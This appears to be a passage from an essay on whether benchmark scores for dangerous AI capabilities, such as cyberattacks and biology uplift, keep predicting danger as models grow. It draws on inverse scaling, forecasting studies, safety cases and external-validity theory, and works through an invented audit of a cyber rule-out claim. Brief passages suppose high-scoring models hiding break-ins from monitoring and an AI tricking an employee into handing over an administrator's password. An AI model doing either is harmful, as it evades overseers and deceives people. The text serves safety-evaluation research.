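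Evaluators would also have to keep retired benchmarks in the count. Suppose half of all working benchmarks fail with each new generation of models, and evaluators forget the ones that failed. Of eighty benchmarks, ten will survive three generations, with a combined record of thirty successes and no failures. Each of the ten still has an even chance of failing at the next generation. Published cases could easily be biased the other way, because a benchmark that suddenly misleads people makes a better story than one that keeps working. Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's research tasks all stopped being useful for the leading models at about the same time, but three well-known failures don't establish a failure rate.

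Another difficulty is that a benchmark belongs to several types at once, and each type might have a different record. Cybench is a cyber benchmark, a public benchmark, a set of tasks written by people and a test that a program can score. Going by the saturation study, "curated by experts" might be a better class to use than "private". However, "unsaturated" means only that a benchmark still separates the best models, which it may do without tracking any danger.

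Entrenchment helps somewhat in choosing how to group benchmarks. Psychologists have used "multiple-choice test" and "test of practical skill" in predictions for a century, so those categories are a more sensible place to start than a category like "benchmarks released on a Tuesday". But psychologists used them to test people, so evaluators would still have to find out whether the same categories matter for models.

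I know of no record that would support or refute the overhypothesis for dangerous capabilities. For now, the track records of earlier benchmarks provide very little evidence that a new one is valid.

### Trends that continued

The record of scores themselves is much longer, and some of their regularities have held up well. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. When an old benchmark becomes too easy to distinguish the strongest models, newer ones can replace it, so the index can remain useful longer than the individual benchmarks in it.

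In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch AI's later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

Someone forecasting from the scores before April 2024 would have done worse. Epoch AI found that the index rose about 90% faster after that date than before, so the earlier rate was roughly 8 points a year. Starting from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023, that rate gives about 153 by September 2026, which is 14 points too low. The index has risen steadily since 2024, but nobody could have predicted the faster rate from the earlier scores.

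METR's time horizon has a similar history. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months. Growth looked exponential from 2019 until METR began to run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. But METR estimated in January 2026 that the doubling time was 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for models since 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 13-fold at the slower rate and almost 300-fold at the faster one.

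The horizon kept growing exponentially, as forecast, but it did not keep doubling every seven months. Goodman's riddle arises even for successful forecasts like this one, because past scores fit several regularities and a forecaster had to choose one.

### Trends that reversed

Other trends changed direction. In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that eleven tasks won prizes.

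In one of these, called hindsight neglect, the model judges whether somebody was right to take a bet. Taking an even chance of winning $30 or losing $5 is a good decision even if the person then loses. The prompt gives examples in which good bets happen to win and bad bets lose, then a question in which a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome.

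Jason Wei and colleagues then gave all eleven tasks to Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Their paper, *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), reports the following:

| Behaviour as PaLM models got larger | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Got worse and then better again (U-shaped) | 6 |
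| Kept getting worse | 4 |
| Kept getting better | 1 |

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also found that GPT-4 reversed the decline on hindsight neglect.

Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier distractor task alongside the real one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the distractor leads to the wrong one. Let *u* be the chance that a model understands the real task, and *d* the chance that it falls for the distractor when it doesn't understand. If the model does neither, it guesses, so its overall accuracy is *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)/2.

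| Model | Understands the task, *u* | Otherwise falls for the distractor, *d* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Large | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |

Both skills improve steadily, but accuracy falls and then rises. An evaluator who had tested only the small and medium models would probably have expected the large one to score below 19%.

These tasks also test Goodman's rule. In 2022, the results for a typical prizewinning task fitted both "accuracy falls as models get larger" and "accuracy falls up to the largest size tested and rises after that". The second hypothesis was closer to the truth for six of the eleven tasks, although the first seems more likely if judged by entrenchment alone. The second looks like a typical grue hypothesis, with a turning point exactly where the evidence ran out.

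A defender of Goodman could fairly reply that larger models had improved on most tasks, which supported an overhypothesis with the opposite prediction. But that prediction would have been wrong for the four tasks on which performance kept getting worse. Distinguishing those four from the rest would have required some knowledge of how models solve each task.

### How predictable is a single task?

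The prizewinning tasks were chosen for their unusual behaviour, so they don't show how often trends reverse. David Owen examined more ordinary cases in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He predicted models' scores from those of models trained with a tenth as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for overall performance on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

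Averages are easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had independent errors of typically 18 points, their average would be off by only about 4. The actual error was 6, which suggests that some of the errors are shared, although Owen's two sets of tasks were not identical.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could also change the trend completely. But some single measures extrapolate well. According to its GPT-4 report, OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

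*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difficulty. On a multiple-choice question, the probability that a model gives to the correct option may rise smoothly with scale. But the model is marked right only if no wrong option gets a higher probability. If the correct option rises from 20% to 30%, the model's answer becomes correct if the most popular wrong option stays at 25%, but remains wrong if that option rises to 35%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

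The most reliable forecasts are of broad averages, but safety policy thresholds usually concern a particular skill, such as writing exploits. A developer who predicts the average to within 6 points may still be 18 points off on that skill, and so could misjudge whether a model crosses the threshold.

### A steady score can stop meaning the same thing

All of these studies ask whether scores follow a trend, which is a different question from whether a score still indicates danger. The trend in the index can be written as

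expected score = 150 + 15 × (years since August 2025).

The constant-validity hypothesis concerns P(*D* | *S*, *c*), the probability that a model meets the criterion (*D*) given its score (*S*) and capability level (*c*). The equation for the trend doesn't include *D*, so no amount of evidence for the trend can establish how scores relate to danger.

Suppose four generations of models score 20, 35, 50 and 65 on a benchmark, gaining 15 points each time. The first three complete a simulated attack 1%, 3% and 8% of the time, so an evaluator expects about 18% for the fourth. But if the fourth has gained a skill that the benchmark doesn't measure, it might succeed 60% of the time, even though its score rose by the same 15 points as before.

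A trend can also break while the benchmark remains valid. When progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, the old trend failed, but a score of 140 may have meant the same thing as before, with models just reaching it sooner. When the trend on hindsight neglect turned U-shaped, the test may have measured the same mistake accurately throughout.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how easy they are to notice. Wei and colleagues discovered the reversals by giving the same questions to larger models, which takes little more than computing time. But rerunning a benchmark on a new model gives only that model's score. To find out whether the score still indicates danger, someone has to observe the criterion again.

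A developer who wants to forecast danger from a trend needs the score to stay on trend and the benchmark to stay valid. If there is a 90% chance that the score stays on trend, and a 70% chance that the benchmark is still valid if it does, there is only a 63% chance that both hold. In August 2025, a forecaster with the right growth rate could have predicted Astra's index score to within about a point, but that would not have been enough to determine whether Astra would be High or Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI needed further evaluations to decide.

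## How to test whether validity extends past a threshold

OpenAI's further evaluations of Astra suggest that a developer can address all of these worries by testing every new model before release instead of extrapolating. Some developers even test the exact version they release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, notes in a November 2025 table that the final biological safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were done this way.

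A developer who retests doesn't need to forecast a new model's score on the exercises, and forecasts for single skills are often poor. But the developer still has to interpret the score. If the model scores 30% and the developer concludes that it can't attack a company, that conclusion depends on how older models with similar scores behaved.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes this step explicit. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In the template, the developer replaces the claim "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" with "the model fails this set of exercises". The replacement depends on the further claim that the exercises and test conditions represent the real task. Retesting shows whether the model fails the exercises, but gives no evidence that the test represents the real task.

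Retesting can also come too late. OpenAI's rule for Critical models restricts further development, so the company may have to act before it has a finished model to test, using only evidence from earlier models.

### Describing both ends of the inference

According to Reynolds, support for extending a result to new cases usually comes from four sources. Evaluators can observe some of the new cases, or vary the features that might change the result. They can use background knowledge about which differences matter. They can also repeat the study on a different family of models, at a different site or in a later period.

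Reynolds has evaluators describe what they observed and what they want to conclude in the same five fields, so they can find out what evidence they need. A hypothetical example is the claim that "a score below 40% on this cyber test rules out a full network attack by the next model".

| Field | What evaluators observed | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Eight older models, with the evaluators' tools | The next model, with any tools an attacker adds |
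| Population | 400 exercises and one simulated network | Real company networks |
| Conditions | Two hours per exercise, no defenders | Weeks of work against active defenders |
| Outcome | Exercises solved, and control of the simulated network | Control of a company's whole network |
| Period | Models and tools of the past two years | From the model's release until its withdrawal |

All five fields differ, and each difference needs its own evidence. People easily miss this when they use one phrase, such as "cyber capability", for both columns. Reynolds gives a real example from legal software. Vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested products from two large vendors, both vendors' products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

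Two sound results can also give a wrong prediction when combined. Suppose benchmark scores predict how often models break into a network, and a monitoring system stops 90% of break-ins on average. The system might stop far fewer of the break-ins by high-scoring models if those models are better at hiding. To combine the results, evaluators need to know how well the monitoring works at each score level.

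### Predicting newer models from older ones

Evaluators can use models they have already tested to check how well weaker models' results predict those of stronger ones. Suppose they have run each of the eight older models on the exercises and 20 times on the simulated network. They fit the relation between score and success to the six weakest models, then use it to predict how often the two strongest took over the network. If the relation changed somewhere between the sixth model and the eighth, the predictions will probably be wrong. Leaving out two models at random would be an easier test, because the remaining data would usually include models both weaker and stronger than those left out.

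The test can miss a fairly large change. If the relation predicts a success rate of 20% and the true rate is 40%, a test with 20 attempts at the usual 5% significance level will detect the difference only about 58% of the time. More attempts would make detection more likely, but they wouldn't increase the number of models tested. Reynolds warns against treating hundreds of results from one system as if they came from hundreds of systems.

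For a rule-out inference, evaluators also need to hold out a recent model that scores badly, ideally a small version of a current one. The developer wants to know about a new model with a low score, but the strongest older models probably have high scores, so predicting their results shows only that high scorers behave as expected. If the held-out model scores 30% but attacks the network as well as older models that scored 60%, a low score already indicates less about a model's limits than it used to.

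As with any record of past successes, no holdout can reveal a break above the strongest model evaluators have checked.

### Measuring the criterion directly

The developer can also run the new model on the simulated network itself. If it fails every attempt, the formula for a benchmark that has never failed gives a 95% upper limit on its success rate of 26% after ten attempts, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. The ten failures of Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated network are therefore compatible with a success rate of one in four.

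Reynolds uses limits like these to classify claims as supported, defeated or unresolved. In his invented example, a law firm accepts substantive defects in at most 3% of the memos that an AI system drafts and a lawyer reviews.

| Defects in 200 memos | Relevant 95% limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| 2 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| 18 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |

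With two defects, the observed rate is 1%, but the data don't exclude a rate above 3%. The firm shouldn't treat the result as a pass, though it can collect more cases.

Direct measurement can detect a break even if nobody has thought of its cause. It misses whatever the simulation leaves out, such as active defenders. It also doesn't show that the benchmark works. Reynolds calls relying on the direct result "replacement", because the developer no longer needs the benchmark for this decision. A developer who can run 100 simulated attacks with every model might still use the benchmark to decide which models to examine first.

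### Changing the conditions or the family of models

Evaluators can also keep the model the same and change the time limit, the tools, or how much the task looks like a test. If the score hardly changes, it probably doesn't depend much on those features, but if it rises sharply, the original score understated what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type in a benchmark, and 71% with better tools.

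Evaluators can only vary features they have thought of, using tools that exist.

They can also leave out one company's models at a time and check whether the relation between score and success found in the other companies' models holds for the ones left out. This can reveal a relation that depends on one company's training methods. But it misses changes that every company makes at about the same time, such as the move to reasoning models.

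### Deciding in advance what would end the reliance

People who trust a benchmark can usually explain away a bad result. If a low-scoring model takes over the simulated network, they might say the model was lucky or the network was unusually easy. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to write down, before they see the decisive data, which differences could defeat the claim and which results would count for or against it.

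For a benchmark, they should also write down why they expect it to work. For example:

> The exercises indicate skill at attacking networks because solving them and attacking a network both require writing working exploits. We will stop relying on them if a model that scores below 40% takes over the network at least twice in 20 attempts, or if any model gets most of the way through without writing an exploit.

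A model with a true success rate of 1% would trigger the rule about taking over the network less than 2% of the time, while a model with a 20% rate would trigger it 93% of the time. The condition about exploits tests the explanation itself, so it can give a warning before any low-scoring model completes an attack.

Writing this down doesn't make the explanation true. Reynolds also admits that evaluators can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes, though they would at least have to do so openly.

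### Which differences evaluators can adjust for

Most discussions of whether a result generalises are lists of what could go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call these "threats" and contrast them with "licensing assumptions", conditions under which a result carries over. They suggest that researchers prefer to list threats because doing so looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. A developer who rules out a danger needs a licensing assumption, stated or not.

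Their theory of transportability sets out when researchers can use experimental results from one population to estimate a causal effect in another that they can only observe. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations may differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) uses these marks to represent unobserved factors that could produce the differences. Formal rules then determine whether the old experiments and the new observations together are enough to estimate the effect.

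Suppose that access to a model raises novices' chance of completing a biology project by 1 percentage point and trained technicians' chance by 20 points. If 90% of the people in a trial are novices, the average gain is 2.9 points. If half of the likely attackers are technicians, the gain among attackers is 10.5 points. The general formula is:

P′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P′(*z*), summed over *z*.

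Here *y* is success, do(*x*) means that an experimenter gives people the model, *z* is their experience, and the prime marks the new population. The formula works if the two populations differ only in how experienced people are.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes this kind of difference from two deeper ones: a cause may have a stronger or weaker effect in the new population, or it may work through a different mechanism. A more capable AI model could differ in both ways. It might give novices better advice, or it might watch them through a camera and correct their mistakes. Either would change P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*), and evaluators can't correct for that by reweighting results from an older model.

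Transportability therefore helps evaluators work out what they must assume and measure. It can also show that no amount of data of the kind they have would be enough. But they still have to find out whether the assumptions in the diagram are true.

### The extrapolator's circle

Finding that out can lead to what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains it with animal experiments in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Toxicologists study rats because they can't ethically poison people. To know that rats are a good guide, they need to know that the poison acts similarly in people. But if they already knew how it acts in people, they wouldn't need the rats.

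Trott objects to assuming that old and new cases are alike whenever we know of no reason to think otherwise, because extrapolation would then be easiest to justify where we know least.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process where an important difference is likely, ideally a late stage that every effect has to pass through. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. Mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not, and human cells in a dish developed the same type of mutation as rats. The researchers could conclude that rats were the better guide to its effect on humans without running the full experiment on people.

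The same approach could work for a network attack. If every route to control of the network requires administrator rights, evaluators could test only whether the new model can get those rights. If it can't, it can't complete the attack. But it's a strong assumption that every route requires them, and a model that failed every technical exercise might still succeed by tricking an employee into handing over an administrator's password.

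Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps much with predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. Someone who plans to hand out mosquito nets in a region that has never had any can't yet observe whether people there will hang them over their beds or fish with them. Researchers can still test some parts of the process in advance, such as whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes.

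Before a model exists, its developer is in much the same position as the person planning to hand out nets. Once the model exists, the developer can test it on single stages of an attack, including those that were hardest for earlier models. Retesting is therefore more useful than it first appeared, provided that evaluators look beyond the total score. If they test every stage, they escape the circle by studying the new model directly, but they no longer need the older models. That matters if the aim was to show that old evidence could be carried forward. According to Khosrowi (2021), successful extrapolation requires the old evidence to remain relevant.

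### Precursors and safety margins

A developer can leave a margin below a dangerous capability rather than try to locate it exactly. It looks for a precursor, an easier skill that models should acquire first, and strengthens its safeguards when the precursor appears. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the policy threshold.

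*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what has to be true for such a warning to work. The dangerous skill must require the precursor, and evaluators must be able to elicit the precursor from any model that has it. They must also track everything that makes models more capable, including compute, algorithms and data. Finally, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill must be wide enough for a test to take place after the first appears and before the second does. Barnett and Thiergart argued that nobody could rigorously justify the assumptions that the precursor is necessary and that the gap is wide enough.

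Suppose a developer tests a model each time its training compute quadruples, and the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests.

| Gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill | Chance that a test falls in the gap |
|---|---|
| Two doublings or more | 100% |
| One doubling | 50% |
| None | 0% |

If the gap were one doubling, the developer could fix the problem by testing twice as often, but more frequent tests wouldn't help if there were no gap. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that both skills could appear at the same time if a single underlying improvement produced them. The dangerous skill might also appear first.

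A defender of margins can reply that a margin only has to cover likely errors. Goemans and colleagues come close to this view. They accept that some claims in their template could be false, but expect that even an imperfect safety case will make developers reason more rigorously and show where people disagree. Their template also includes a margin, because it starts with the least sophisticated attacks that could cause harm. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

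A margin is a good defence against moderate errors. If a developer is worried about models that score 60% and acts at 40%, it can underestimate the effect of better tools by 10 points and still act in time. An error of 66 points, the size of the gain in the GPT-4 Turbo example, would exceed the margin. A margin also doesn't help if a model becomes more dangerous without scoring higher, for example by giving much better practical help with the same knowledge.

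Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about evaluating misuse than about evaluating whether AI systems might cause harm on their own initiative. To judge misuse, evaluators only have to draw out a model's abilities better than any attacker can, not find everything it can do. Having a version that doesn't refuse requests gives them an advantage, but they lose much of it if someone steals the model.

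### An audit of one claim

We now work through the claim that a score below 40% rules out a full network attack by the next model, which has just scored 34%. To make "rules out" precise, suppose the developer requires 95% confidence that the model would succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts. All the evidence in the table is invented.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model would score below 40% on more exercises of this type | It solved 136 of 400, so the upper limit is 38% | Supported |
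| Older models that scored below 40% rarely took over the simulated network | Four models failed all 80 attempts, so the upper limit on their average rate is 3.7% | Supported |
| The relation between score and success held for the strongest older models | A fit to the six weakest predicted 3 and 6 successes in 20 attempts; the two strongest had 4 and 7 | Supported |
| The relation holds across companies | All 14 successes came from one company's models | Unresolved |
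| Recent models with low scores are no more dangerous than old ones | One small recent model scored 36% and failed all 20 attempts, so the upper limit is 14% | Unresolved |
| The model would still score below 40% with better tools and more time | Its score rose to 52% | Defeated |
| A model that fails on the simulated network would fail on a real one | None | Unresolved |
| The claim will stay true after release | None | Unresolved |

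The claim fails as worded, even though three of its parts are supported, because attackers don't have to use the evaluators' tools. Evaluators also can't use the old relation to interpret a score of 52%, because the older models were tested with worse tools. They would first have to give the older models the new tools and rerun everything.

The number of exercises also matters. If the model had solved 34 out of 100, its score would have been the same, but the upper limit would have been 43% and even the first row would have been unresolved.

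A more direct fix would be to run the new model on the simulated network 100 times with the better tools. If it failed every time, the developer could rule out a success rate above 3% on that network with those tools. That conclusion would not depend on the score of 34%.

It would still be unclear whether the results carry over to real networks. Active defenders make an attack harder, so failure against an undefended simulation is some evidence that a system would also fail against a well-defended company. But a real company also has employees to deceive, old equipment and forgotten accounts, which may offer routes that the simulation lacks.

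The last row can't be settled before release because nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance. For these, Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring how people use the model and writing a procedure for revising the safety case. Reynolds adds that an update reopens only the parts of an argument that it affects. If someone publishes a better hacking tool, evaluators have to rerun the tests that depend on tools, but they don't have to rewrite the exercises.

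### The cost of a wrong rule-out

The developer in this example accepted a 5% success rate, and the test results can't show whether that was reasonable. Reynolds treats both the tolerance and the level of confidence as choices that people must justify by the consequences of being wrong.

Let *C* be the cost of needlessly restricting a safe model and *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous one without the necessary safeguards. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, an unrestricted release has the lower expected cost only if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

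*p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose the developer thinks, before the test, that there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous, and suppose a harmless model always scores low. The more harmful a mistake would be, the smaller the share of dangerous models the test can miss. The last column shows how many dangerous models evaluators would need to have tested, with every one scoring high, to be 95% confident that the test misses a small enough share.

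| Harm of a wrong rule-out, as a multiple of *C* | Acceptable chance that a low scorer is dangerous | Share of dangerous models that may score low | Dangerous models needed, all scoring high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 44% | 6 |
| 99 | 1% | 4% | 73 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 747 |

Evaluators might find six models that can take over a simulated network, but they are very unlikely to find 73, and the 73 wouldn't be independent. For severe harms, a record of past scores can't meet the standard by itself, even if it contains no failures. The developer would need direct tests, or good evidence that every attack requires a skill the model lacks. It could also use safeguards to reduce *L*. If they made a wrong rule-out ten times less harmful, the requirement in the bottom row would fall to about that in the middle row.

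These figures show how the amount of evidence required grows, but nobody can measure *L* or the initial 20% precisely. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because a numerical one would suggest a precision that evaluators don't have. A strict standard also has drawbacks. If a developer withholds a safe model that is good at finding software flaws, people can't use it to repair those flaws.

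Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden of proof on developers. Where the risk is high, they want development to stop unless outside experts agree that the assumptions behind the tests are very likely true. Reynolds would let a developer with weaker evidence make a narrower claim, such as approval for a limited use. This approach seems workable for a legal assistant or a model that the developer offers only to a small group of vetted users. It is harder to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the model or limit how people use it.

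A developer acting in its own interest would tend to set a higher tolerance for risk than the public would, because it loses revenue if it delays a safe model, while other people suffer much of the harm if it releases a dangerous one. If it sets the tolerance after seeing the score, it can also choose one that the model already meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which organisations define acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risks.
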